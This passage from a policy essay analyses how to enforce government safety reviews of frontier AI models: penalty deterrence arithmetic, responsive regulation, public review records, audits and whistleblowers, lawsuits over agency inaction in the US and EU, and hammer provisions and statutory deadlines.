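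According to Forlini, officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before lifting the restrictions. This supports the government's case, since it is what officials would do after finding a genuine flaw. The account would be more convincing if officials had said what the flaw was, why it justified stopping access worldwide and what Anthropic had fixed. Without those details, other developers can't tell which kind of jailbreak would lead to a similar order.

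A court might not have helped either side find out. In *Chaney*, the Court defended leaving an agency's inaction unreviewed partly because judges can review the agency once it acts. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for controls on commercial technology, exempts decisions under it from the ordinary judicial review statute. If the directive rested on that Act, Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on constitutional claims. To prove selective enforcement, a company generally has to identify a similar competitor that officials spared and show that the officials had an improper motive. A review law with published criteria would make that comparison easier, because officials would have judged both companies' models by the same tests.

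### When breaking the rule pays

A developer that considers only money will skip a review if it expects to gain more from an early launch than it expects to lose in penalties. Let *G* be the gain, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance that the developer actually pays it. The penalty deters if:

p × F > G

If skipping a review brings a launch forward by four weeks, and each week is worth $50 million (the figure used earlier for the cost of delay), the developer gains $200 million. The table shows the maximum penalty for one continuing breach by a developer with annual worldwide turnover of $40 billion. It compares only the size of the penalties, although the laws prohibit different things.

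| Penalty | Maximum in this example | Chance of sanction needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, after the grace period | About $20,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act, 28 days in breach of an emergency order | $280 million | 71% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 17% |

The chance of sanction is the product of several chances. If officials detect half of such breaches, take action on 30 per cent of those they detect and win 70 per cent of their cases, *p* is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 10.5 per cent. The penalty would then have to exceed $1.9 billion, more than the EU maximum in this example. If officials took action twice as often, about $950 million would be enough. If they announced that they would not enforce the rules, *p* would fall to nearly zero and no realistic fine would deter a breach.

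Making a developer surrender its profits, as California wants OpenAI to do, isn't enough to deter violations on its own, because a company that loses its $200 million gain about one time in ten still comes out well ahead on average. Stopping the model quickly works better. If officials can reliably suspend an unreviewed hosted model after one week, the gain falls to $50 million, and a penalty of about $480 million is enough to deter the developer at the same 10.5 per cent chance of being penalised.

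Real companies also worry about customers, staff and reputation, and many would obey a law even if breaking it carried little penalty. Those concerns probably matter least in a close race, when a four-week lead seems most valuable.

### Warning first or enforcing the law as written

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the best-known case for flexible enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which proposes a pyramid of sanctions. An agency starts with persuasion and, if the company keeps resisting, moves up to warnings, fines, suspension and finally loss of the licence. It returns to persuasion when the company cooperates. Most cases should end near the bottom, because companies know they could lose their licence. An agency with only one drastic sanction often won't dare to use it, so it needs intermediate sanctions.

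AI review suits this approach partly because the same few developers come back every few months, so an agency can reward cooperation and remember bad faith. A company that missed one test by mistake might get a week to run it, while a company that hid a result would face suspension. But close, repeated dealings make it easier for developers to capture the agency. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the power to bring cases themselves. SB 53 gives outside groups none of these powers over its safety duties.

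Zachary Price argued in *Enforcement Discretion and Executive Duty* (2014) that the American Constitution limits the executive's power not to enforce a law. English kings once claimed the power to suspend laws or to excuse favoured people from them, and Parliament declared this illegal in 1689. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Price concluded that officials may decline individual cases and set priorities when resources are short, but that without authority from Congress they may not suspend a law for a whole category of people or license violations in advance. By this standard, the written assurances to the companies that carried TikTok went too far.

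The main objection to Price's rule is that it could hide leniency. An agency that can't announce a policy may still excuse the same breaches one at a time. Outsiders can criticize a published policy, but they would find it harder to check whether these individual decisions treated companies alike. Officials can answer most of this objection by publishing the factors that guide them without promising anyone immunity.

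Price and *Responsive Regulation* agree more than they seem to. Both can accept a warning for a first offence, because it is a decision about one case and the company knows that worse may follow. A blanket suspension fails on both accounts, because it isn't limited to one case and officials who have promised not to act can't escalate against a company that resists. Limited resources, the usual excuse for broad non-enforcement, are also a weaker excuse in AI than in the immigration cases that reached the Supreme Court. Federal officials could never arrest everyone who was in the country unlawfully, but they could open a file on every AI developer if there were only five.

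An agency could begin with warnings for late paperwork and disputed wording, because it can correct a mistake in those cases later. If a developer is about to publish the weights of an unreviewed model, the agency should immediately issue a suspension order, because no later order could recall the weights once they were public.

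## Making skipped reviews visible and open to challenge

Officials can't suspend an unreviewed model, and nobody can sue over one, unless someone knows the review was skipped. Developers rarely complain about a test that officials left out, and an agency has little reason to disclose its shortcuts. At present, outsiders depend on what developers and testers choose to publish. They know Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 only because Anthropic said so in its system card. They have had no comparable way to check CAISI's work since its public reports stopped in June.

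### A public record for each submission

A law could require the agency to keep a short public record of every submission. The table shows the entries for an invented model.

| Entry | Invented example | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Complete file received 3 March, decision 15 April, release 20 April | A release before the decision |
| Track | Full review, changed to short review on 12 March | A downgrade during a busy month |
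| Risk areas | Hacking: full test. Biology: benchmark only. Loss of control: not tested | A risk that nobody examined |
| Access | Nine working days with the release version, four of them without safeguards | Testing only on an early version or behind the customer's filters |
| Deadline extensions | One, of 15 days, to repeat a hacking test after a bug | Extensions in nearly every case |
| Waivers | Chemistry test excused because the model scored no higher than its predecessor | One company receiving most of the waivers |
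| Responsible official | Name and post | Whom to question |

The agency should open the record when the developer files, even if it keeps the entries sealed until release. If officials create the record only when a review ends, abandoned reviews go unrecorded. The 2024 bill in the U.S. Senate would have left a similar gap by requiring yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, but not on the models that officials chose not to review. Officials would also have had to explain a decision only when they prohibited a model, and only to its developer. A yearly report should count submissions as well as reviews.

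Clinical trials offer some evidence that a public register can expose breaches of a rule, though publicity alone may not make people comply. American law requires many trials to register and to report their results within a year of completion. In 2020 three outside researchers, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, used the register to check 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41 per cent had reported on time and 36 per cent had not reported at all, yet the government had fined nobody.

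### What has to stay confidential

The agency has to keep its test questions secret, because developers could train models on them. It also has to protect working jailbreaks, security weaknesses, trade secrets and unannounced launch dates. It can be a crime for American officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so cautious officials will withhold anything they are unsure about. The statute should therefore list the entries that are public.

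Even a bare record could help someone planning to misuse a model find one marked "biology: not tested", and it could show developers which tests the agency drops when it is busy. The agency could publish the number of untested risk areas immediately and name them once it has finished the tests, or after 90 days at the latest. Without the 90-day limit, an official could keep a skipped test hidden by never running it.

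The full file should go immediately to people who can keep it secret, such as the agency's inspector general, security-cleared auditors and legislative staff, and a judge reading it in private. The developer could see its own file except for the test questions, but its competitors could not see any of it.

### Routine inspections and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for legislators to supervise an agency. In "police patrols", they examine a sample of its work on their own initiative. With "fire alarms", they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions and complain, and legislators respond to the complaints. It argues that Congress has good reasons to prefer fire alarms, because patrols take up time on work nobody objects to, while complaints direct legislators to problems voters care about.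 Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) notes political scientist Morris Fiorina's point that routine oversight takes effort and brings members little electoral reward.

"Fire alarm" oversight, which relies on affected people to complain, works badly for AI review because the harm is rare and the evidence is secret. It works well for a late pension, because the pensioner notices at once and knows whom to call. Suppose an agency reviews 100 AI models a year and skips the biology tests on 20 of them. If one model in 100 poses a biological danger, and one in ten of those dangerous models causes visible harm, skipped tests would lead to visible harm about once every 50 years. An auditor who checked ten of that year's 100 files at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one model whose biology tests were skipped.

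Complaints would also come mostly from developers, who object to slow or strict reviews but not to lenient ones. An agency that responds only to complaints will therefore tend to become faster and more lenient.

### Auditors, insiders and second reviewers

Legislators can make up for their own lack of interest by requiring an audit office to inspect a random sample of files every year. The GAO has done similar work on the EPA's chemical reviews. It can't force an agency to change, but by its own count agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. Hearings can add pressure once an auditor has found a problem. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* found that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave.

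Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate and can demand files quickly, but the president can remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 at once, and a federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. An AI agency also needs an outside auditor, such as the GAO, because an administration that wanted lenient reviews could dismiss an inspector general who reported them. Secrecy may limit the outside auditor, though. The GAO has often struggled to get information from intelligence agencies, so it might find NSA reviews under the American AI Security Act hard to audit.

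Testers are usually the first to know when a manager cuts a review short. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent. But 82 per cent of the employees who were named said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

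American law protects federal employees who report lawbreaking or serious threats to public safety. But they can take classified information only to certain officials, and intelligence staff have narrower protections. Anonymity offers little help in a small team. If an agency has only two biology testers, a manager can easily guess who reported a missing biology test. It would be safer to ask every tester, in every review, to list the tests they wanted to run but couldn't. The auditor could read those lists without anyone having to become a whistleblower.

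A second reviewer can catch a shortcut before the model is released. In 2000 the US Patent Office began requiring a second look at business-method applications before approval, and approval rates in that class fell steeply. Weaker applications from the internet boom may explain part of the fall. For AI models, the second reviewer might only need to approve each waiver and each dropped test, which could take a few hours. The second reviewer should report to a different manager, since someone with the same backlog has the same reason to accept the shortcut.

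### Suing for a missing review in the United States

American courts can sometimes order an agency to carry out a review. *Heckler v. Chaney* protects an agency's decision not to punish a breach, but the agency has less freedom over work the law requires. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies, courts must compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

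The Supreme Court read this power narrowly in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups argued that the Bureau of Land Management had failed to protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles. The Court held that a claim can proceed only if an agency failed to take "a discrete agency action that it is required to take". The law required the bureau to preserve the land's suitability as wilderness but let it decide how.

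By that standard, a duty to "test each covered model for biological and hacking risks within 30 days" would have a much better chance of being enforced than a duty to "ensure that frontier models are safe," which would probably be too vague. The verb matters too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, a court rejected a suit over river herring because the law said only that the Commerce Secretary "may" develop a management plan. The 2024 Senate bill also used "may" for starting an AI review.

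If the statute sets no deadline, most courts decide whether a delay is unreasonable by weighing six factors from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as the TRAC factors:

- A "rule of reason" must govern the time the agency takes.
- Any timetable that Congress has provided can help define what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
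- The court should consider how faster action would affect the agency's other priorities.
- The court should consider which interests the delay harms, and how badly.
- The court doesn't need to find that the agency acted improperly.

Courts usually give most weight to the length of the delay, and often find it unreasonable after two or three years. One court ordered the workplace safety agency to propose a rule on ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, after a three-year delay. In the TRAC case itself, the court tolerated a five-year delay. A frontier model would probably be obsolete before such a suit succeeded.

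A statutory deadline helps challengers, but courts disagree about how much. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the Interior Department had missed a deadline to designate habitat for the Rio Grande silvery minnow, partly because Congress had frozen spending. The appeals court held that courts must order an agency to act when a statute says it "shall" do so by a deadline. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., weighs the TRAC factors even when an agency has missed a statutory deadline. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), it refused to order the FDA to speed up a company's generic-drug application that had passed a 180-day limit. The FDA was late with all such applications, so an order would only have moved Barr ahead of other applicants. An overloaded AI agency could make the same argument about almost any late review.

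The plaintiff must also show a concrete injury. A developer can easily show one when a default hold blocks its launch. Under default release, the developer can launch, so it has no injury. A member of the public who fears that someone will misuse the model would probably fail to show one, because a court would consider the danger too speculative.

If the law required the agency to publish its review records, outsiders could find it easier to sue over a missing record than over a missing review. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed voters to sue for information that they said the law required a political group to disclose. A researcher might similarly sue for a review record that the agency had failed to publish, though in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Court took a stricter view of when missing information counts as an injury.

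Even if a suit succeeds, the court can order the agency to act but can't dictate the result, so a hurried two-hour test might satisfy the order unless the statute sets minimum requirements for a review.

Lawsuits can also end up determining an agency's priorities. In November 2000 the US Fish and Wildlife Service said that court-ordered habitat work had used up its money for protecting new species, and it largely stopped adding them for the rest of the fiscal year. This isn't always harmful. *Officious Intermeddlers or Citizen Experts?* (Eric Biber and Berry Brosi, 2010) found that the species outsiders petitioned or sued over were at least as threatened as those the service chose itself. According to Yeatman (2014), supporters of suits over missed deadlines saw them as a remedy for agencies that industry had captured. But outsiders know little about an unreleased AI model, whereas biologists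 outside government can study a rare fish. Developers would probably bring most AI suits, and those with the best lawyers would get their models reviewed first.

### Failure to act in the European Union

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows suits against EU institutions that unlawfully fail to act. The claimant first calls on the institution to act. If it doesn't state its position within two months, the claimant has two more months to sue. An outright refusal usually ends this route, and the claimant has to challenge the refusal instead.

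Member states and EU institutions, including the European Parliament, do not need to show a personal interest to sue an institution for failing to act. A company or individual can sue only if the institution should have addressed a binding act to them, or if the missing act would have concerned them directly and individually. A developer waiting for a decision might qualify, but a campaign group worried about someone else's model almost certainly would not.

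This procedure can work when the duty is specific. EU law required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals in biocides by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, and Sweden sued. In December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law, and the Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. Claimants would have a much weaker case under the AI Act, because it allows the Commission to evaluate a model but doesn't require it to. EU residents can also complain to the European Ombudsman about poor administration, but the Ombudsman can only investigate and make recommendations.

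### Hammer provisions

A legislature can avoid the need for a lawsuit with a "hammer" provision, under which a strict rule takes effect automatically if an agency misses its deadline. Congress used several in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, after losing patience with the EPA's slow progress. The EPA had to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes disposed of on land, such as in landfills. If it missed the final deadline for a waste, the law generally banned land disposal of that waste.

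Although companies often gain from regulatory delay, the threatened ban gave them a reason to want the rules, because a late standard would have left them with waste and nowhere to put it. For some groups of waste, Congress set a milder interim penalty that allowed limited disposal to continue. The EPA left many of those wastes under the interim rules but issued the remaining standards by 8 May 1990, when the full ban was due.

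The same law gave the EPA six months to set standards for any waste it listed as hazardous after the amendments passed, but imposed no automatic ban if the agency missed the deadline. The EPA missed those deadlines, according to its *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and the EPA agreed to a court-supervised schedule. After that case and another, the EPA issued four sets of rules between 1991 and 1998.

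The contrast is good evidence that hammers work, because the agency, the statute and the type of task were the same. But the hammer may have caused some of the other delays, by giving the EPA a reason to put its staff on the wastes the hammer covered first. The Congressional Research Service cites a case study in which hammers led to the neglect of other duties, left decisions to lower-level staff and arguably allowed too little time for some scientific questions.

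A default hold already works like a hammer for a single AI review. Congress could also use hammers to make officials write the rules on time. One hammer in the FRONTIER Act could require at least a short review of every new version of a covered model until the Commerce Department defines "substantial modification." Another could require government testing if Commerce has not licensed any private verifiers by a fixed date. Developers would then have reason to press Commerce to finish.

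Congress would have to write detailed fallback rules itself. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, a commentary on the waste law, compares many of that law's provisions to agency regulations. A detailed AI test written into a statute could be obsolete before the deadline arrived.

Officials also have to be willing to impose the penalty. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester 2024) describes the three-year deadline in the REAL ID Act of 2005, after which federal agencies could not accept driving licences that fell short of new standards, including for boarding flights. Enforcing the deadline would have caused chaos at airports, and the government postponed it until May 2025. A penalty that stopped every new AI model would probably be postponed too.

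### Where the staff time goes

Ordinary statutory deadlines have weaker effects. Gersen and O'Connell (2008) studied how American agencies write regulations in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*. About 8 per cent of rulemakings had a statutory deadline. Deadlines made agencies about 100 days faster on average, as Wu (2025) reports in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, but agencies still finished an average of 386 days late. Rulemaking typically takes one to two years, so 100 days is a modest but useful gain.

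Gersen and O'Connell also point out that agencies move staff from work without a deadline to work with one. They found that agencies facing deadlines were more likely to issue interim final rules, which can take effect before the public has commented. An agency can therefore save time by cutting procedure instead of working faster.

An AI agency with a 30-day limit for reviews would face the same pressure. Its managers would probably take testers away from work with no deadline, such as building new tests, rechecking released models and reviewing a random sample of low-scoring ones. The agency's records could show every review finished on time while this work went undone. The law should set a yearly minimum for it and require the agency to publish how much it does.

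Wu proposes rewarding agencies that meet deadlines by relaxing judicial review of their rules. The same reward would work badly for model reviews, because testers can already meet a deadline by dropping a test, and lighter scrutiny would give them another reason to do so.

Public records and audits take staff time too. If officials expect auditors to criticise every judgment, they may write long defences of routine decisions. In the earlier queueing example, a team that spends about seven working days on each review and runs at 80 per cent of capacity misses 55 per cent of its deadlines. An extra day of paperwork per review would raise the share of missed deadlines to about 80 per cent, but an extra hour only to 58 per cent. Software could fill in the dates, access and completed tests from the agency's own logs, so testers would only have to explain the tests they dropped and the waivers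 they granted.
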